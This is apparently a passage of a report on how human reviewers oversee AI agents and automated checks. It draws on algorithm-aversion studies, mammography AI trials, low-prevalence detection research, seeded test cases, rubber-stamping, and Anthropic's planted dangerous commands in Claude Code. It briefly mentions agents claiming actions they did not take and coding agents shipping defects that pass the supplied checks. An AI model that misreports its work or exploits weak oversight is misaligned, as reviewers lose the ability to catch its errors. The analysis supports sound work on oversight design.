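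The reviewer receives a short packet instead of the whole run. It contains the user's objective, the relevant policy rule, the disputed turns, the agent's actions and their results, and the state of the system before and after. It also includes the software's finding, each model judge's verdict and confidence, and a summary of why they disagree. Records take precedence over claims, so an agent's statement that it shared a file does not count as evidence that it did.

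BLINDSPOT's reviewers label runs that have already finished, while a card company's agent has to choose what happens next. The benchmark separately lists possible interventions, including allowing an action, narrowing it, asking for clarification, blocking it and escalating it. Its description of each tool also has a field stating whether the action is reversible. The following file combines these elements for an invented rule-only conflict in which a customer is trying to buy tyres at a shop 1,900 miles from home.

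| Part of the file | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the company allow a $640 payment to a tyre shop? The customer is waiting at the till. |
| Rule | "Forbid any purchase more than 1,000 miles from home unless the customer has bought something along the way." A trained agent may waive it after confirming the customer's identity. |
| Recorded facts | The shop is 1,900 miles from home. The terminal read the card's chip. The last purchase was near home five days ago. The customer made the same drive in each of the past two summers. |
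| Not established | Whether the customer is travelling now. The system found no purchases on the route, but he may have paid in cash. |
| *After the agent's first answer:* rule's verdict | Forbidden, because the distance exceeds 1,000 miles and there is no purchase along the way. |
| *After the agent's first answer:* learned judgment's verdict | Permitted, with an estimated fraud risk of 4%. Estimated reasons: earlier summer trips and the chip reading. Against: the amount is unusually high for this customer. |
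| Source of the conflict | The rule considers only purchases on this trip, while the model also considers earlier trips. |

This order differs from BLINDSPOT's packet, which includes the judges' verdicts with the evidence. The agent can still infer from the rule's text that it forbids the payment, but does not see the model's estimate until after giving a first answer. The file then lists the options and how easily the company could undo each one:

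- **Allow the payment.** The company probably cannot recover the money once the shop has fitted the tyres.
- **Call the customer on the number already on file, then decide.** This costs a few minutes and commits the company to nothing.
- **Allow a smaller payment.** One tyre would limit the loss to $160 and might get an honest customer back on the road.
- **Refuse.** The company can lift the refusal later, but by then the customer may be stranded or may have paid another way.
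- **Pass the case to a supervisor.** The payment stays on hold, so this suits a case in which the agent cannot confirm the customer's identity.

Listing these options matters because a choice between "approve" and "reject" leaves out the most useful one, calling. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also asked for options beyond accepting or rejecting the agent's proposals.

On BLINDSPOT's answer form, the reviewer names the evidence behind the decision, gives a short reason and states their confidence. The reviewer can also answer "unresolved" when asked whether a violation occurred. The card company should add separate questions on whether the rule applies and, if so, whether to waive it. In the tyre case the rule applies, so an agent who confirms the customer's identity and approves the payment is granting a waiver.

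The form should also ask what the agent checked outside the file. An answer of "nothing" is acceptable for some cases, but an agent who gives it has made the decision using the same information as the system.

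## Whether reviewers side with the machine or against it

A reviewer who knows that one verdict came from a written rule and the other from a model may favour one because of its source. Psychologists have found preferences in both directions.

### Two laboratory findings

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants whether to tie their pay to the future predictions of a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. Some participants first watched the algorithm make predictions. They were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than the others, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

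Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite in six experiments. Participants estimated something about a picture, or predicted how popular a song would be or how attracted two people would be to each other. They then received advice and could revise their answer. Researchers measure the influence of advice as

(revised answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

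Someone who first guesses 160, is advised 180 and settles on 170 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Members of the public gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had no reason to think the algorithm made mistakes, while Dietvorst's had seen it make them. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than the public did, and Logg and colleagues report that this made them less accurate.

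Most reviewers of escalated cases are more like the professionals and Dietvorst's participants, because they do the work every day, form their own view and see the machine's errors. In the running example, 282 of the 300 purchases that only the learned judgment forbids are harmless, so an agent who calls the customers will repeatedly find the model wrong on the first morning.

### What moves people one way or the other

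*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, explains the mixed results with two conditions. People favour the machine when they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need to be tailored to the individual. When both conditions hold, people prefer the machine by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, and otherwise they prefer the human by 0.50. The preference for machines is weaker when studies measure what people do instead of what they say.

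Many escalated cases fail the second condition, because the point of asking a person is often to take account of the customer's circumstances. People are also reluctant to use algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective, according to research cited by Dietvorst and Bartels (2022). Deciding whether to honour a gambler's earlier request to block his own card seems more subjective than deciding whether a thief has the card. So an agent will probably give the model less weight in the gambler's case, even if the model's estimates are equally good in both.

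Information about performance can reverse a preference for humans over machines. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study that had reported a general preference for human medical providers. They found that participants preferred the human only when both had equally good records, and clearly preferred the machine when they knew its record was better. The apparent conflict with Dietvorst's result may arise because reading a success rate is different from watching individual mistakes. A reviewer might accept that a model is right more often than a colleague and still lose patience with it after ten false alarms.

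### A panel that knew who had raised the alarm

The closest real test is ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening trial at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, described in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023). Two radiologists and a commercial AI program each read every mammogram without seeing the others' opinions. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists, not necessarily the same ones, discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. During this discussion, they could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked.

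A later analysis, published in *Radiology* in 2025, covered 54,991 of the women and compared the panel's decisions by who had raised the flag. The figures below are from *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, AuntMinnie's report on the paper.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share the panel recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
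| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel recalled 263 of the 1,858 women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and about 9 of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 86 of the 1,886 whom only the AI had flagged, and 19 of those recalled had cancer. Flags from the AI alone therefore led to about twice as many cancer diagnoses from about a third as many recalls.

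The panel also gave a radiologist's flag more weight than the AI's when two of the three readers flagged a woman. It recalled 57.2% of women flagged by both radiologists and 38.6% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, although cancer was ten times as common among the women it recalled from the second group. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had found nothing suspicious made the panel more likely to dismiss flags raised only by the AI.

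Favouring colleagues also led to unnecessary recalls. If only the AI's flags had gone to the panel, it would have recalled 861 women and found 246 cancers, according to the 2023 paper. With only the two radiologists' flags, it would have recalled 1,629 women and found 250 cancers, which is 768 more recalls for four more cancers.

### The women the panel did not recall

These figures don't show whether the panel recalled too few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. A panel that recalls only the most obvious cases will find cancer in a large share of them, whether or not it was right about the rest. To judge the panel, we need to know how many of the other 1,800 women had a cancer that further tests would have found, and the hospital didn't test them.

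If the panel had recalled these women at the rate it used for a lone radiologist's flags, it would have recalled about 181 more. Six cancers among them would have matched the 3.4% found among the women recalled on a lone radiologist's flag. Six seems a small number to expect, since 22% of the women recalled on the program's flags had cancer, but the panel had already picked out the cases it found most convincing. The researchers say the panel might have recalled fewer of these women because the signs were harder for a radiologist to see, not because it mistrusted the program. They planned to count the cancers that appeared before the next screening, although some of those would not have been visible at the time of the trial.

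In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from two London centres, with about 39 months of follow-up, so they already knew what had happened to the women. They replaced the second reader's original opinion with that of a Google AI system and had 22 readers, working in pairs, settle the cases that needed arbitration.

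Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings and 34.0% of those found at the next screening. The arbitrators dismissed most of these early warnings, leaving only 8.8% and 8.1% of the cancers flagged, and the system found these cancers barely earlier than two human readers would have.

In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and on 2,307 of the 3,124 women it had wrongly flagged. About 96% of their decisions to overrule it were therefore right. As with overrides of drug alerts, a rate this high mostly reflects how rare the real problems are.

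Some of the 93 dismissals were also more reasonable than they look. Radiologists had recorded the location of the cancer in 84 of these women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, so the arbitrators were right to see nothing there. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and in another 20, the cancer and other areas. The remaining 4 had more than one cancer, and the AI had found only one.

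Earlier mammograms may have misled the arbitrators. These were available for about three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with half of all the cases arbitrated with the AI, and the AI did not use them. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen no change since the last image and concluded that nothing was wrong. A main reason for asking a person is that they have extra information, but that information can also lead them to dismiss a correct warning. An agent might approve a fraudulent transaction because the customer has made the same trip before.

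### When reviewers listen to the machine

Radiologists in Germany sided with the machine much more often. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the program raised a "safety net" alert when it classified a mammogram as suspicious and the radiologist did not. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of those recalled women had cancer.

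The program triggered its alert on 1.5% of mammograms, whereas the Stockholm program alone flagged 3.4%. The alert also went to the radiologist who was reading the image, whereas in Stockholm a panel reviewed the flagged images knowing that two colleagues had cleared them. Either difference could explain the higher acceptance rate, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. A designer can change both how often the model flags a case and what the reviewer learns about earlier opinions.

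*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, changed the reviewers' instructions instead. When the human readers decided not to recall a woman and the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again. The researchers told them to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious ones. This explicitly permits a reviewer to act on weak evidence, which may matter when the default is to trust a colleague.

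Reviewers' stated trust in a machine is a poor guide to their behaviour, and those who consider themselves sceptical can still show automation bias. In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted a program for finding bleeding in the brain when it agreed with them, and only 2 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Yet the breast radiologists in Pesapane's experiment abandoned a correct view for the AI's altered rating in a third of readings.

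### Call workers who corrected wrong scores

People sometimes catch a machine's errors in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. A risk-assessment tool scored each call, but a fault made it miscalculate some of the information about families' past contact with child welfare services. The workers used the scores but did not follow them blindly, and their freedom to contradict the tool reduced the effect of the errors.

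The workers could do this because the correct history was still in the data system, so a worker who looked it up could see that a score made no sense. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, they also drew on their experience and on outside information to investigate calls despite low scores. The radiologists who missed cancers when the AI gave no warning could check it only against the same images.

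This study has an advantage over the laboratory experiments because its workers were handling real allegations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people might behave differently with hypothetical calls. It shows that workers resisted wrong scores, but not that each decision to investigate was right. The workers also had authority to disagree and time to look something up, so a card company that gives its agents three minutes per case and no access to earlier purchases should not expect similar results.

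### Telling the reviewer which side is the model

In the running example, a reviewer would not do well by either generally trusting or generally distrusting the model, because the model is right in 480 of the 488 conflicts where it permits the purchase but in only 18 of the 300 where it forbids the purchase.

An agent who stops trusting the model after a run of false alarms may also start to doubt its approvals, which are nearly always right, and refuse honest customers. If the agent instead comes to trust the model because its approvals are so reliable, they may refuse too many of the purchases that only the model rejects.

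If agents upheld the model's objections at the same rate as the Stockholm panel upheld the AI's, 4.6%, they would uphold about 14 of the 300. At least 4 of the 18 bad purchases would then go through, even if all 14 refusals were correct. A company can run the same check on its own figures, since agents who uphold a smaller share of objections than ought to succeed must be letting some bad actions through.

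Hiding the source might reduce the bias, but none of these studies compared reviewers who knew the source with reviewers who did not. Hiding it is also difficult in rule-only conflicts, because an agent has to know a rule exists to waive it. In judgment-only conflicts, agents don't have to waive anything, so the screen could show that a check flagged the purchase and list the facts behind the flag. Agents might still guess the source from the kind of reason given.

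Hiding the source also hides how often this kind of objection is right. It may be better to show that record, for example that 18 of the last 300 objections of this kind were justified, next to 8 of 488 for the rule's objections. Pezzo and Beckstead's reanalysis suggests that people respond to such figures. An agent may read "6%" as permission to approve everything, so the company should also state what a missed fraud costs compared with a wrongly refused purchase.

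Designers can also give reviewers some control over the model's proposal. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing a smaller payment gives an agent a similar choice. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found that various interventions reduced aversion by a modest 0.23 on average. But reducing aversion makes people use the algorithm more, which helps only when the algorithm is right.

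A company could find out whether to hide the source by showing it on a random half of its judgment-only conflicts, hiding it on the other half, and comparing how many frauds the agents stop and how many honest purchases they refuse. To avoid the gap in the Stockholm results, it would also have to find out later which approved purchases were fraudulent, including those the model had flagged.

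## Catching violations that are rare

Reviewers can also miss bad actions because they rarely see them. In the running example, 26 of the 788 conflicts, or about one in 30, involve an action the system should stop. At three minutes a case, a reviewer sees one every hour and a half on average.

Psychologists have described two effects that make people worse at finding rare violations. In the *vigilance decrement*, people detect fewer targets the longer they have been on watch. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 by asking people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step, which they missed more often as the session went on. In the *low-prevalence effect*, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been working. Rest may reverse the vigilance decrement, but it doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect,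 because violations are still rare when the reviewer returns. Alert fatigue is a separate problem caused by irrelevant warnings.

### How much rarity matters

The best-known experiment on rarity is in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Volunteers looked for a tool in images of overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The card company's agents would miss about 2 of the 26 bad actions at the lower rate and about 8 at the higher one.

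Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, added a middle level of target prevalence. Their volunteers missed 10% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 19% when they appeared in 10%, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. Half of the volunteers did the rare-target trials first and half did them last. The order made no systematic difference, so the misses were due to rarity and not just to tiredness.

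The effect also appears in trained professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a Boston hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the special session, Wolfe reports in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. He suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that screening misses. The researchers had picked fairly subtle cancers, so the 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate.

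*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in airport staff. The screeners checked five sets of X-rayed bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Threats were rare in all but the fourth set, where the screeners did better, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the set with more threats came late.

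The rarity of each kind of target may matter, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, an agent who is good at spotting stolen cards may miss a type of fraud that turns up once a year.

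### Why people miss rare targets

A reviewer can miss a fraud because it looks like an honest purchase, or because the reviewer demands too much evidence before refusing. Signal detection theory separates these causes. Suppose each case gives the agent an impression of how suspicious it is, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for harmless actions and another, *d* standard deviations higher, for bad ones. The agent refuses any purchase whose impression exceeds a threshold *t*. Then

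share of bad actions missed = Φ(*t* − *d*)

share of harmless actions refused = 1 − Φ(*t*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The gap *d* measures how well the agent can tell the two kinds apart, and *t* measures how much evidence the agent demands.

With *d* = 3 and a threshold of 1.52, the agent misses 7% of bad actions and refuses 6.4% of harmless ones. If the threshold rises to 2.48, the agent misses 30% and refuses 0.7%, although its ability to tell bad actions from harmless ones is the same.

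Most of the low-prevalence effect seems to be a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, this threshold rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, measured across people, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

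Raising the threshold makes sense for an agent who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. In the running example, the lower threshold produces about 2 missed bad actions and 49 wrongful refusals, or 51 mistakes, while the higher one produces about 8 missed bad actions and 5 wrongful refusals, or 13 mistakes. But on the earlier figures, a missed bad action costs the company 100 and a wrongful refusal costs 5, so the company loses about 425 with the lower threshold and about 809 with the higher one.

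For 762 harmless conflicts and 26 bad ones, the threshold that minimises the company's loss is

*t* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln[(762 × 5) / (26 × 100)],

or about 1.63, at which the agent misses 8.5% of bad actions. If both mistakes cost the same, the formula gives 2.63 and a miss rate of 35%. A company that scores its agents on the percentage of correct decisions is thus rewarding them for letting frauds through. It should score them on cost instead. Simply urging them to be careful is unlikely to be enough, because Fleck and Mitroff warned their volunteers not to fall into answering "absent" automatically, and they still missed 31% of the rarest targets.

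Other causes may add to the shift. People seem to stop looking sooner when targets are rare. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that explanation for searches of moving scenes, so early quitting may matter less there. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching at 10% or 50% prevalence and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, making the work more varied will help more than rewarding agents differently.

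Some misses are accidental keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their volunteers reverse their previous answer by pressing a key. At 2% prevalence, this cut the miss rate from 27% to 10%, which matched the miss rate at 10% prevalence. Their volunteers took less than three seconds per image, so the gain would probably be smaller for an agent who spends three minutes on a case. But letting agents reopen the last case costs almost nothing if the payment has not yet gone through.

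### Rare targets with AI support

Reviewers of conflicts may drift towards the threshold of the machine they work alongside. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists, who did not know the proportion, read the set without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI program whose threshold matched that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

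| Readers | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

A lower threshold seems to explain part of the change between the first two rows, and the researchers think the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because the original readers were different radiologists who could see earlier images and reported symptoms. The study readers were also worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. By the formulas above, the gap *d* was about 2.4 for the original readers and 1.3 for the study readers without AI.

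With AI, the radiologists moved back towards the program's threshold. One reader position changed from flagging to clearing on 66 mammograms, 25 of which showed cancer, and the other on 102, 32 of which showed cancer. Together, the two positions changed from clearing to flagging only six times. Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings, but inconsistency alone would not be so lopsided.

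When only the rule flags a case, an agent who sees the model's "permit" is under pressure to approve it, both because fraud is rare in such cases and because the model is nearly always right.

### Seeding the queue

A company can make targets less rare by placing *seeded cases*, which are test cases with known right answers, in an agent's queue without notice. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag and notifies the screener afterwards. Many countries require it, mainly for training and monitoring. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not.

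Becker and colleagues tested whether seeding itself improves detection. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and the researchers scattered 50 extra images containing a target among 150 ordinary ones. Detection in the ordinary images rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with no significant rise in false alarms. Students also improved without being told the answer after each seeded image, but only on the letter that appeared most often in those images.

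The benefit did not spread to other targets. When every seeded image contained the same letter, students became no better at finding the other letter. Eye-tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter seeded most often, which may explain why. A company that seeds only gift-card frauds is unlikely to make its agents better at spotting a stolen card used at a distant petrol station, and it cannot seed a fraud that nobody has thought of yet.

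To raise the prevalence in a queue of *N* cases containing *B* bad ones to a target share *π*, the company needs

*s* = (*πN* − *B*) / (1 − *π*)

seeded cases. For the 788 conflicts, reaching 10% takes 59 seeded cases and about three hours of review. The company should put about 45 of these among the rule-only conflicts and 13 or 14 among the judgment-only ones, where bad actions are already more common. Reaching the 50% of the laboratory's easy condition would take 736 seeded cases and 37 hours, almost doubling the work.

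Fleck and Mitroff's figures suggest that 10% prevalence would reduce misses from about 31% to 19%, not to 7%. That would take 59 reviews and stop about 3 more bad actions, a benefit worth 300 reviews. Becker and colleagues raised the share of images with a target by more, from 20% to 40%, so their results do not show that 59 cases would be enough.

Seeded cases also have to be convincing. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a research summary, warns that projected threats may not yet look real enough to change screeners' beliefs about how common threats are. A card company can copy real past frauds, but an agent who tries to phone the customer will find out that the case is a test. The system could end the case then and tell the agent that calling was the right choice. Separately, seeded cases can measure how carefully an agent reviews.

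### Bursts, breaks, second readers and feedback

A company can also concentrate the practice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven countermeasures, and that only bursts of trials with many targets and feedback increased detection of rare targets. The bursts also raised false alarms, which the card company can tolerate because missing one bad action costs as much as refusing 20 honest purchases. A warm-up of 20 past cases, half of them frauds, on each of five working days would take 100 reviews and would pay for itself if it stopped one more bad action.

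The table compares seeding with a second reader. A measure pays if each extra bad action stopped costs fewer than 100 reviews.

| Measure | Extra reviews | Extra bad actions stopped | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed to 10% prevalence | 59 | 3.1 | Misses fall from 31% to 19% |
| Seed to 50% prevalence | 736 | 6.0 | Misses fall from 30% to 7% |
| Second reader for every conflict | 788 | 5.5 | Each reader misses 30%, independently |
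| Second reader for judgment-only conflicts | 300 | 3.8 | Each reader misses 30%, independently |

On these figures, light seeding is the best value, and a second reader is worth having only for judgment-only conflicts. Even there, the figures overstate the benefit of a second reader, because two agents facing the same rare frauds will tend to miss the same ones. Becker and colleagues report mixed results on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so a second reader can still match seeding on detection, and the case for seeding is that it costs less.

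Short sessions are meant to limit the vigilance decrement. A five-minute break after every half-hour of review would add about 6.6 hours to the 39, the time needed for 131 reviews. The breaks would be worthwhile only if they raised the detection rate by at least five percentage points, and it is uncertain whether they would. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that the signals in classic vigilance tasks appear only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A card agent's case file also stays available to the reviewer. The decrement is a greater danger for someone watching a process live, such as a person in the driving seat of an automated car.

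Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds shifted more when they learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback on seeded cases avoids the problem because those cases contain a target.

Researchers have also tried misleading feedback. In one study that Caruso and colleagues describe, volunteers found more targets after being told that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also reports a benefit. A company that lied to its agents about their mistakes would risk losing their trust in later corrections. It could instead tell them about each real fraud they approved as soon as a customer disputes the payment.

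### Losing the skill

An agent may also become less able to recognise fraud when software handles most of the routine work. This *loss of skill* differs from automation bias because it appears even when the software gives no advice.

Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that could turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish centres before the centres introduced AI with those done without it afterwards. Experienced doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured only what doctors found without AI, so it does not show that patients examined with AI did worse.

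In the running example, the two checks settle 9,212 of the 10,000 actions without a person. The agents never see the 72 frauds that both checks catch, which are probably the clearest examples, or the 9,123 ordinary purchases that show what honest spending looks like. Experienced agents may remember cases like these, but new agents never learn them. If the model fails or thieves change their methods, the company will need people who can judge a purchase without the model.

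Agents can keep in practice by regularly deciding some routine cases with both verdicts hidden. These cases can come from the random sample of purchases that both checks permit. But mixing 500 such purchases into the conflicts would cut the share of bad actions from 3.3% to about 2%, and the company would need about 114 seeded cases instead of 59 to raise it to 10%. Holding a separate practice session that included some of the 72 obvious frauds would keep the share in the queue from falling.

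## Testing whether approvals are real reviews

An agent who can recognise a fraud may still *rubber-stamp* it, meaning approve it without examining it. An approval rate alone is not enough to detect rubber-stamping, and neither is a hospital's override rate. A perfect reviewer of the 788 conflicts in the running example would approve the 762 harmless ones, or 96.7%. An agent who refused 26 cases at random would have the same approval rate but would stop, on average, fewer than one of the 26 bad actions.

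An approval rate of 100% is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models build and test, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. But the test needs enough cases. An agent who stops 80% of bad actions and never refuses an honest customer would refuse about 2.6% of the conflicts. That agent would approve 50 cases in a row about a quarter of the time, and the chance of approving every case drops below 5% only after about 112 cases. The company also needs a source other than the agent's own decisions, such as customers' disputes, to learn how many cases were bad.

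Attentive people can also look careless if they are judged by a count of their approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with AI coding agents, cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

Better evidence comes from how long the reviewer spends on each case, how many planted bad cases the reviewer stops, and whether outcomes would differ without review.

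### Time per case

In the tyre-shop file, the agent sees about 100 words before giving a first answer. Reading them takes around 25 seconds, so an agent who approves the payment after five seconds can't have read them. Very fast approvals can therefore expose rubber-stamping, but slow ones don't prove that the agent reviewed the file, because an agent can leave it open and do something else.

The company may be causing the fast approvals. If it allows 10 hours for the 788 conflicts and requires an answer to each, the agent has 46 seconds per case. That is enough to read the file but not to phone the customer, the step most likely to uncover something the system missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the median review time with the time available, and keeping an action out of the review queue if a competent reviewer would need longer than that. The company would do better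 to review 200 cases properly, apply its default verdict to the rest and record those as unread.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they receive from AI agents, then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported.

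### Confidence and activity

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested whether reviewers know when they have reviewed badly. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 defects with usable results, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor test of whether they reviewed well.

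Counting their actions is not much better. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but in 23 they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and then refunding it in full would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example might not. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the task's defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

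Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Part of that gap must be time spent repairing the code, so it overstates how much longer they spent looking. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who resolved one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. A company should likewise compare an agent's review times with that agent's usual times before comparing them with a colleague's.

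### Whether the reviewer changes the outcome

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but leave the reviewer without the time, evidence or authority to exercise it. One test it proposes is to check whether, in past cases, reviewers were able to change the outcome. The card company can also check whether their changes improved it.

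The next table does this for the 788 conflicts, using the earlier costs of 100 for a missed bad action, 5 for a wrongful refusal and 1 for a review. Unreviewed purchases are assumed to go through.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad actions stopped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 2,600 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 3,388 |
| Refuses 26 cases at random | 96.7% | 0.9 | 3,428 |
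| Stops 80% of bad actions, refuses no honest customers | 97.4% | 20.8 | 1,308 |
| Perfect | 96.7% | 26 | 788 |

The random reviewer is the worst of the five and has the same approval rate as the perfect one. To fill in such a table with real figures, the company needs to know what would have happened without review. It can find out by letting the default verdict apply to a random sample of low-value conflicts and counting the frauds that customers later report. It also has to follow up some refusals, because a wrongly refused customer may pay with another card and never complain.

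### Anthropic's planted commands

Claude Code can ask a developer to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The two rates alone don't show whether users are reviewing the commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect safety reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A user may also reject a safe plan because they wanted something else.

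Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it included a case with a known right answer. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier judges actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

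The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier let 116 through, and the testers had stopped only 6 of those, or 5%. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the kind of decline Turan's fatigue simulation assumed. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

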